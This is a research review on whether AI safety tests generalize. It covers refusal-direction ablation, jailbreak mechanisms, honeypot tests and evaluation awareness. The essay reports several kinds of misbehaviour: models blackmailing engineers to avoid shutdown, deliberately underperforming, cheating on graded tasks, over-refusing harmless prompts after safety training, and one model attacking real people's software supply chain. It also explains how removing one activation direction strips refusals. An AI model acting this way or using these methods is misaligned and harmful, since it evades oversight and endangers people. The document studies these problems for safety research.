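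FIBS therefore shows that a large, carefully balanced training set can produce lie detectors that work in several unfamiliar settings, but not that they will work in all of them. Most of its training transcripts are artificial, and only 5.5% contain any written reasoning. Long agent transcripts also caused false alarms unless the follow-up question was quite specific.

### Training a model to be honest

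These studies all test detectors, but the same question arises when developers train a model to be honest, since the model could learn to tell the truth only in situations that resemble its training. No study seems to have tested honesty training with comparable controls, although a few provide partial evidence.

*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that general honesty training raised honesty from 27% to 65% across test settings in which models say things they believe to be false. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), fine-tuning on responses selected for honesty significantly reduced how often models lied when they had an incentive to, though the experiment covered only a few open models. Fine-tuning on responses graded for deception made lies more successful without clearly changing their number, so a test that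 only counts lies could miss this effect.

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted the models' knowledge made them only slightly more dishonest on unrelated tasks. If honesty training generalizes as little, a better score on one honesty test may be weak evidence of a better score on another.

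The probe studies suggest a way to test what honesty training teaches a model. A developer could train a model to be honest in plain factual conversations, then test it where the truth would disappoint a user, break a formatting rule or go against an assigned role. If the model became more honest only where honesty was also the expected and obedient response, it would probably have learned to meet expectations.

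## Refusal tests on kinds of harm not seen in training

Developers cannot train a model on every kind of harmful request, so they train it to refuse some kinds and rely on it to refuse the others too. They can test this by leaving a whole category, such as fraud, out of training and checking whether the model still refuses those requests. If it does, they usually conclude that refusal generalizes.

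Testing refusal on kinds of harm not seen in training is stricter than splitting one benchmark into training and test requests. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses a split of this second kind, training models to refuse 80 HarmBench requests and testing them on 296 others.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests other kinds of harm. After training to refuse harmful requests for political persuasion, Qwen3 8B also became safer in other domains, but it refused more harmless requests. Wrongful refusals of borderline political requests rose to 49% when the training data lacked matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and fell to between 3% and 8% when it included them.

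The increase in wrongful refusals can be far larger. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the training method RepBend made Qwen 2.5 7B more resistant to jailbreaks than any other method they tried, but the model then refused every harmless prompt in XSTest. Checking for wrongful refusals reveals this failure, but it doesn't reveal a second problem, which comes from how models represent harm.

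### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in activation space largely controls refusal in 13 chat models. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from four collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, then subtracted the average activations on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones. This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and chat-template token after the user's message. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts.

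To remove a direction from a model's activations *x*, they subtracted the component of *x* that lies along it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*

Here *r̂* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. With this subtraction at every layer and token, the models complied with many harmful requests they had refused before. Llama 3 8B, for instance, wrote an article accusing a US president of heroin addiction. Adding the direction instead led models to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

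If one direction controls the refusal of many kinds of harm, training on some categories should help with others. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of requests with missing information. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals of harmful content, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that should be refused for other reasons. Refusals of different kinds of harm therefore seem to share a mechanism that other refusals use only in part.

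### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

In 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, even though the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. By the last token of the chat template, just before the model starts to answer, they resembled those for other requests it accepted.

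The team tested whether this difference affects behaviour by following a harmless request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and telling the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for the request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No", even though doing so makes a model refuse when it is given the request alone. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful or refuse it without doing both.

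Refusing a harmful request involves at least two steps: recognizing the harm and turning that recognition into a refusal. Suppose a model's internal harm signal responds to 95% of fraud requests, and the model refuses 40% of the requests that trigger the signal and no others. It then refuses 38% of fraud requests. If training on weapons requests raises the 40% to 98%, the model will refuse about 93% of fraud requests without having learned anything about fraud.

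If the signal responds to only 20% of the requests in some less familiar category, the same training raises refusals there from 8% to just under 20%. The fraud test does not reveal this, because it mainly measures how reliably the harm signal leads to refusal. If the signal does represent harm, the improvement on fraud is generalization and not leakage, but it is weak evidence about refusals for harms that the model does not represent as harmful.

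Some evidence suggests that training works this way. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through its published training checkpoints. The directions that separate moral from neutral text were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, but the refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model.

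Reblitz-Richardson then copied parts of the model's moral representation between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Copying more of it increasingly changed the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. This supports the idea that later training attaches refusal to a narrow signal the model already has. The result may not hold for all models, since refusal in Llama 3.1 8B appeared to depend on broader moral content.

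The shared signal could also come partly from vocabulary, since two categories' directions can be similar because their datasets share words. In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace computed directions for seven categories of harm at many points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. Even near the start of training, when the model could hardly have had a concept of harm, every direction separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts with an AUC of about 0.9. Rewriting the test prompts in different words lowered this to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the finished model, the AUC on rewritten prompts was high again, so by then the signal is probably not just vocabulary.

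### What is left when general harm is removed

A category of harm may also have its own signal. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate such signals in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, with similar topics and sentence forms. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless prompt asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. This matching removes many of the differences in wording that affect comparisons with Alpaca.

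The difference between the average activations for a category's harmful and harmless prompts gives that category's harm direction, *v<sub>c</sub>*. A further 100 pairs drawn from all the categories give a general harm direction, *v<sub>g</sub>*. The *category residual* is what remains of *v<sub>c</sub>* after subtracting its component along *v<sub>g</sub>*:

*ṽ<sub>c</sub>* = *v<sub>c</sub>* − (*v<sub>c</sub>* · *v̂<sub>g</sub>*) *v̂<sub>g</sub>*

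The team added each residual to the activations for harmless Alpaca prompts and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five, including fraud and malware, had little or none. The order of the categories by effect size was nearly the same across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

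Adding the residuals also made the models refuse some harmless prompts, but the models agreed less on this effect, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of harmless prompts judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but produced a refusal rate of only 1.0%. The illegal-activity residual raised harm judgements by just 5.1 points but produced a refusal rate of 7.1%. Category-specific harm signals can therefore affect a model's judgement with little effect on its refusals.

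These results suggest that passing a test on unseen fraud requests would depend mostly on the general signal, while passing one on hate speech could depend partly on a signal specific to hate speech. But Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt, so their experiment leaves out the harms a model fails to refuse, which are the most important ones to cover in a test on unseen categories. They also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss some refusals and count other responses as refusals by mistake.

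The team constructed each residual to be orthogonal to the general harm direction (cosine similarity of zero) at the layer where they computed it. But adding a residual at one layer usually made activations in later layers more similar to general harm than adding a random orthogonal direction did.

For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, with general harm at (1, 0) and the residual at (0, 1). If the next layer adds half of the second number to the first, general harm stays at (1, 0), but the residual becomes (0.5, 1), and its cosine similarity to general harm rises from 0 to about 0.45.

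The residuals may therefore cause refusals partly by strengthening the general harm signal in later layers. For the same reason, a developer cannot show that two categories are independent by finding that their directions are orthogonal at one layer. Deleting the general harm direction at one layer does not show independence either, because later layers may rebuild it.

### Fine-tuning can weaken refusal and leave recognition intact

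If recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are separate steps, training should be able to change one without the other. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this with 138 versions of eight chat models, fine-tuned on harmless data such as general instructions, mathematics problems and medical questions. Compliance with harmful requests still rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. One version of Ministral 8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

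The team trained probes to detect harmful requests in each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. In each fine-tuned model, they measured the gap, in standard deviations, between a probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests, and divided it by the same gap in the original model. A value of 1 means the probe separates harmful from harmless requests as well as it did in the original model. The table gives the medians at the two tokens Zhao and colleagues had compared.

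| Source of requests | Refusal after fine-tuning | End of request | End of template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the probe's training data | Weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Same as the probe's training data | Kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Other sources | Weakened | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Other sources | Kept | 0.94 | 0.89 |

On familiar sources, the probes at the end of the request had an AUC of at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, including those that complied with most harmful requests. The change came at the end of the template and was largest in the models whose refusals had weakened most (rank correlation −0.87 across all 138 models). Fine-tuning apparently left the recognition of harm in place but weakened its connection to refusal. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token.

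The AUCs were also nearly perfect partly because the training and test data came from the same sources. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, the harmless ones came from Dolly and Alpaca, and a random split put examples from all four in both sets. On harmful and ordinary requests from new sources, the AUC in the original models was between 0.83 and 0.96. At the threshold set on the familiar data, the probe at the end of the request caught only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests. The contrast between the two tokens still holds on new sources, but these results don't support the claim that recognition stays fully intact.

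A refusal rate cannot distinguish between these two kinds of change. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that refuse normally although their internal safeguards are weak. They do not claim that ordinary training produces such models.

### New jailbreaks on familiar requests

A jailbreak changes the form of a request but keeps its purpose, so holding out a type of jailbreak tests something different from holding out a type of harm. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on five models to predict from the prompt alone whether an attack would succeed.

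When training and test data included all the attack methods, probe accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. The team then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Average accuracy on the unseen attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. Only the probes for Ministral 8B, a model with little safety training, did consistently better.

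The same 300 requests appear under every method, so unfamiliar subjects cannot explain this failure. The probes seem to have learned how particular families of attack succeed. Fomin's probes, by contrast, lost only about one point of accuracy when all jailbreak datasets were left out of training. But they only had to detect malicious prompts, which is easier than predicting whether the model will refuse or comply.

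Experiments by Chua and colleagues suggest why success is hard to predict across attacks. In Llama 3.1 8B, a role-play jailbreak called DAN left the harm signal active and suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR, which rewrites a request until it works, suppressed the harm signal instead. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both, and the activations looked much like those for harmless prompts. A probe that had learned to detect attacks by a weak refusal signal would miss PAIR.

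The team then trained models to activate the harm and refusal signals together. This directly strengthens the link between the signals, so it should help most where the model already recognizes the harm. On a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (full compliance), the average score of Llama's responses to PAIR fell from 0.470 to 0.060. The score fell from 0.655 to 0.010 for PAP, which uses persuasion, but only from 0.350 to 0.290 for CodeAttack.

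Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the gains depend on what the model already represents as harmful. This limited the gains less in Llama 3.1 70B, where the CodeAttack score fell from 0.688 to 0.242. The larger model may represent more of the disguised requests as harmful, but other differences could also explain the result.

### What a contamination check covers

In the same paper, Chua and colleagues checked whether their training data overlapped with their tests, as careful researchers currently do before they report a held-out score. They confirmed that one source of harmful training prompts contained none of the jailbreak prompts used for testing. A second source, used to train some of the comparison models, shared topics with the tests but no exact prompts. The harmless training conversations did not overlap with the tests for wrongful refusals.

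The check rules out copied prompts. But if the team compared whole prompts, a request inside a jailbreak could still have appeared in training, because a jailbreak prompt would rarely match a plain prompt that asks for the same thing. The team also doesn't mention checking the 300 AdvBench requests it used to find the harm and refusal directions. None of these comparisons could show whether the training and test prompts activate the same internal harm signal.

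Such a shared signal may be the intended concept, so it is useful to know how strong the signal was for each test category before refusal training began.

### Two readings of a pass

Suppose a model trained to refuse weapons requests also refuses fraud requests and still answers harmless questions about money. The favourable interpretation is that the model has a general concept of harm and has learned to act on it. Developers want this behaviour, and it probably extends to much ordinary misuse, because models already recognize many common kinds of harm.

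A sceptic could argue that the test added little to what developers already knew, because the models had seen fraud in pretraining and may refuse because of alarming wording that the two categories share. Cao and colleagues found some support for the explanation based on wording. In the original models, the probe at the end of the template flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests from new sources, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. The signal closest to refusal apparently responds to how dangerous a request looks as well as to what it asks for.

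Passing a refusal test on an unseen category of harm is good evidence that the model refuses requests it recognises as harmful, even outside the training topics, provided that it still answers harmless requests that look similar. It is weak evidence about disguised requests or unfamiliar harms, because the model may not recognise the harm in them.

An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Before refusal training, researchers would measure how well the model recognizes each category of harm, both by using a harm direction computed from other categories and by asking the model directly. They would include some harms that the model mostly fails to recognize. They would then train the model to refuse a few well-recognized categories and measure refusal on all the others. For this test, they would pair each harmful request with a harmless counterpart and write both in neutral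 and in alarming wording.

If refusals rose only in categories the model had already recognized as harmful, training would have strengthened only the link between recognizing harm and refusing. If the model also refused harmless requests that used alarming wording, its reliance on that wording would have inflated the score. If it refused more requests involving harms it had not recognized before, and still answered the harmless counterparts, that would show that training had broadened its concept of harm.

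## Alignment training tested on scenarios that resemble it

Refusal tests do not cover harm that nobody asked for. AI agents can do such harm while working through long tasks with tools such as email, files and code. In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional workplaces and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this kind of test a *honeypot scenario*, a situation constructed to give a model an opportunity to misbehave.

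The obvious way to train this behaviour out of a model is to write more honeypots and show the model examples of handling them well. The test scenarios can all be new but have the same plot as the training ones: an AI with an urgent goal, a plan to replace it, and a secret it finds in somebody's inbox.

### Honeypots as training data

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic tested alignment training on scenarios that resembled the training. Anthropic measured misbehaviour as the average rate over three honeypot tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Anthropic finished pretraining the model before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have read about that scenario.

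The team had Claude write tens of thousands of training scenarios with the same structure as the tests. Each gives an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The team collected responses to these scenarios, used another language model to select about 10,000 in which the assistant did not choose the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only to 15%.

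The team then kept the same kind of scenario and improved the responses. It generated them with extra system prompt instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, then deleted those instructions before training. The assistant refused to misbehave in both sets of responses, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the new set. Training on the best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Using almost three times as much data reduced the rate to about 1%.

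In the last dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. These conversations contain no honeypots, since the assistant only gives advice and has nothing at stake.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, assistant declines | about 30 million | 15% |
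| Honeypots, assistant declines and reasons well | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand correct examples of nearly the same situation as the test lowered misbehaviour by only seven points, while training on a much smaller set of quite different conversations nearly eliminated it.

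The advice data also differed from the honeypot data because Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the advice data reduced misbehaviour only to 19%. The advice data's efficiency may therefore come more from the quality of the responses than from their distance from the test. Rewriting the honeypot responses in the same way would help separate the two explanations.

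### Why training close to the test is risky

The advice model and the model trained on 85 million tokens of honeypots did about equally well on the honeypot tests. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for many more kinds of misbehaviour, the advice model had the best overall result, while honeypot training did little to improve behaviour. The honeypot scores could not distinguish the two models, much as new pictures with the old layout could not show whether Geirhos's network had learned shape or position.

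Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on scenarios that resemble the test. Anthropic uses honeypots as a sign of how a model might behave in situations nobody has thought to test. If training stops the model from misbehaving in honeypots but leaves most of the underlying tendency, developers lose a way to detect the problem and gain little safety. The team does consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, because the developer then wants to fix exactly what the test measures.

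The broader assessment is also better evidence because the team used the honeypot tests to compare many versions of its training data. Choosing data by a test score passes some information about the test into training, even if the test and the training data share no examples. The 1% figure therefore probably makes the advice data look slightly better than it is. The choice of data should have affected the broader assessment less, although that assessment also covers a limited set of failures.

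Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released Anthropic models that were trained on honeypots of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model. This fits the experiments, although the models differ in many other ways.

In a smaller result, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that good behaviour may depend on particular features of a scenario. The team thinks that safety training had shaped the character called Claude, and that when the model played a different character, it fell back on other ideas of how an AI behaves.

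Nearly all of Anthropic's earlier harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to these chats made the honeypot scores improve faster during training, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use in answering them. One possible reason is that the model had partly learned to be careful in conversations that looked like chats. The tools and system prompts changed together, so the result does not show how much the tools mattered.

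### Documents that affect only the nearest tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same models on scenarios that resembled their training data to different degrees. The researchers gave two copies of a model about the size of o4-mini a stage of *midtraining*, which comes between pretraining on general text and the later training that makes a model useful. One copy was trained on 230,000 invented documents about AIs that behave well when they have a chance to misbehave, and the other on the same number about AIs that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

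Some of the training articles were developed from the multiple-choice questions in the test that most resembled the training data. On this test, the model midtrained on documents about good AIs chose the aligned answer most often, followed by the model without midtraining and then the model midtrained on documents about bad AIs. The differences were smaller on similar questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety.

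The pattern disappeared on seven chat tests. The two midtrained models scored similarly on five. The model trained on text about good AIs did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on text about bad AIs did better on difficult moral trade-offs. On tests in which the models acted as agents, for example by attempting impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

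A developer who had used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the documents worked. Both midtrained models also did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained on neither set. The researchers suggest that the documents in both sets may simply have made the subject of alignment more prominent, however the AIs in them behaved. If so, part of the gain on the chat tests had little to do with the lesson the documents were meant to teach.

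The experiment covers only one model and one collection of documents, so it does not show that documents never help. Anthropic reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on a large collection of documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Few of the stories were closely related to the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Improvements from such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better responses.

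Anthropic's result may differ from OpenAI's because its documents covered character and reasons at greater length. The later training also differed, since Anthropic's rewarded harmlessness, and the two teams emphasized different tests. Anthropic reports its large gain on blackmail, which is also the only chat test where OpenAI's documents about good AIs led to clearly better results than those about bad ones.

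### The same examples with different lessons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that documents can change how a model generalizes. The researchers first trained models on documents discussing a *model spec*, a developer's written description of how its model should behave, and then fine-tuned the models on example conversations.

In a simple experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B learned the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first read documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had first read documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After learning the cheese preferences, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothing, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. A held-out test about cheese would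 probably have shown no difference between them, because both explanations fit all the cheese examples.

The team also tested the method on honeypots in which an agent learns from a company's email that it may soon be replaced. Training on both the documents and the example conversations reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14% respectively. The advantage of adding the documents may shrink with more data, since on Qwen3 the conversations with written reasoning eventually did about as well without them.

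These tests differed from the training data mainly in form. Each training conversation had one question and one answer, while in the tests the agent had to read many messages, use tools and discover the opportunity for itself. The agent also had to accept its own replacement in order to behave well.

The spec already covered almost exactly what the honeypots test. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why the ends may not justify the means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage a calm attitude to being replaced. The reduction is good evidence that a model can apply a principle learned from documents and simple chats to agentic work, which is the kind of generalization the developers wanted. It is weaker evidence about misbehaviour that the spec does not discuss, such as cheating on a task when nobody has threatened the model.

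### Training on beneficial traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reports OpenAI's most optimistic results. They wrote conversations designed to bring out 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. In one, a user asks about a medical study the model supposedly cited earlier, and the model earns reward for withdrawing the claim because it cannot verify it. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

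On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Many independent researchers built these tests, using their own formats and grading methods, although a good number of the tests came from inside OpenAI.

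Two experiments checked whether shared subject matter could explain the gains. In one, the team removed all the conversations about health and science, and scores on health and mental-health tests still rose. In the other, every conversation about beneficial behaviour concerned health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. On coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, it avoided cheating in 40% of cases, versus 13.6% for the comparison model.

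A third experiment used the same conversations but changed what the model was rewarded for. Rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved results on seven of ten representative tests, while rewarding general helpfulness and following instructions significantly improved none. Familiarity with the conversations therefore cannot explain the gains.

A more cautious manner might explain some of the improvements. The model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. But on prompts that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. A more careful tone doesn't easily explain the coding result either, because software checks whether the model cheated.

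The training and test scenarios in these experiments differ more in subject than in the traits they involve. For example, a health conversation that rewards admitting an error and a coding problem that tempts a model to fake success are both about honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests may depend on the same underlying features as their training data. They regard this as part of their hypothesis because they believe a few broad tendencies govern much of what alignment tests measure.

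There is a good case for counting the gains as generalization, because the general tendency towards honesty that training shares with the tests is what OpenAI wanted the model to learn. The 53 tests also seem to measure more than one thing. Across OpenAI's models, the average rank correlation between two alignment tests was only 0.107, though the scores were more closely related than chance would produce. Gains on 44 of the tests are therefore harder to dismiss than gains on 44 versions of one test would be.

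### How a model could learn the look of a test

Anthropic's honeypot and advice experiments, OpenAI's midtraining study, model spec midtraining and beneficial-trait training all scored what models wrote or did, which does not show what happened in the models' internal representations. Nobody measured, for example, how close the activations on test scenarios were to those on the training data. Representation leakage is therefore one possible explanation for the narrow gains from honeypot training, but these experiments do not establish it.

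If there was a shared shortcut, an obvious candidate is whether a scenario looks like a test. Honeypots tend to have features that are rare in ordinary work. For example, the system prompt may give the AI one overriding goal, the emails may contain exactly the facts needed for blackmail, and a deadline may leave little time to consult anyone. Suppose a model already represents the difference between staged and ordinary situations, which it could have learned from fiction and articles about AI tests. Training rewards the careful response whenever the situation looks staged, but the training data contains few opportunities to misbehave in situations that look ordinary. A model can therefore fit the data by learning to behave well in general or only when a situation looks staged. Both rules also produce good scores on new honeypots.

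Honeypot tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves in deployment. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of the tests as staged and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 20% of the scenarios it takes to be real. It will misbehave in 2% of tests. If only 5% of comparable situations in deployment look staged, it will misbehave in 19% of them.

A scenario's staged look does not necessarily make a model behave well. According to Kutasov and colleagues, before the new training Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. After training on honeypots, the same staged look could therefore prompt caution instead of blackmail.

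*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It can develop without any honeypots in training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked o3 through a period of reinforcement learning aimed only at improving its capabilities. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. Reasoning about graders and rewards increased on both kinds of test, and the researchers think such reasoning may help a model whenever training rewards high scores.

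Later alignment training had mixed effects on o3. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers say they cannot yet tell whether o3 learned to be honest for the right reasons or to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning. In another scenario, where a high test score would prevent the model's deployment, o3 reasoned about graders or oversight more often and deliberately underperformed more often.

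### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 allow a rough comparison between training with and without honeypots. According to the Opus 4.5 system card, as quoted in *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, Sonnet 4.5's training included prompts resembling honeypots, including the kind used in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic left these prompts out of Opus 4.5's training and instead used chats, much like the advice data, in which users' problems had convenient but unethical solutions.

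Opus 4.5 remarked that it was in a test about as often as Sonnet 4.5, though it should have done so less often if honeypot training made such remarks more likely. Both models made them less often than Haiku 4.5, whose training also included honeypots. Anthropic suspects that teaching Opus 4.5 to think harder about users' motives contributed to its rate.

The models differed more when Anthropic added directions to their activations that made them mention tests less often. Anthropic derived some of these directions by comparing prompts that suggested a test with prompts that did not, and took others from SAE features related to evaluation awareness. Adding the directions increased misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect on Opus 4.5.

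This is the pattern to expect if Sonnet 4.5, unlike Opus 4.5, behaved well partly because it recognized tests. Unlike the training experiments, this evidence also involves a change to the models' internal representations. It is still indirect, because Anthropic changed other things between the two models and steering did not eliminate remarks about tests. A reader's comment on the same post adds that a direction used for steering may capture other traits besides awareness of tests, such as a willingness to say controversial things. One of those traits could then cause a change in misbehaviour.

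### How often current models recognize tests

Published figures on evaluation awareness measure different things, and the lowest usually count cases in which a model mentions a test without being asked. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in work by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Counting only disclosures would have suggested that the problem was shrinking, even though recognition had increased.

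UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties developers rely on to monitor models are weakening. One finding, described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), is that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. The 96% figure covers all runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility, including any in which it rejected it, and does not measure how often the thought changed what the model did.

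Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a measure more closely tied to behaviour, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains. An automated investigator examines a transcript with tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

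A model that took a test to be real might have behaved better or worse, and cheema points out that the card gives little or no information about which, or by how much. Without this, a reader cannot use the 43% to correct the model's safety scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a related limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

### What awareness does to test scores

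The clearest sign of inflated scores comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The experiment added one line to a honeypot prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

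Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of the honeypots in a larger set, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose grading had real flaws. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned to recognise what a test looks like. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls the results tentative. The added line changed behaviour in one environment, and one programming task is too little for a firm comparison.

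In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reports a similar effect. Removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and adding that awareness reduced it.

But awareness of being evaluated can also lower a score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks at OpenAI. All six did worse in tests than in comparable situations from real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it correctly what the evaluation measured raised its score, and telling it incorrectly lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly.

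A model that believes a test measures persistence might proceed despite a warning that it would heed in real work, which would make its safety score too low. In such cases, the relevant shared feature may be what the model thinks the examiner wants, which can differ between tests that look alike.

During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that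 nothing is real. The stated belief may be an excuse, and the attack in this incident could have done real harm.

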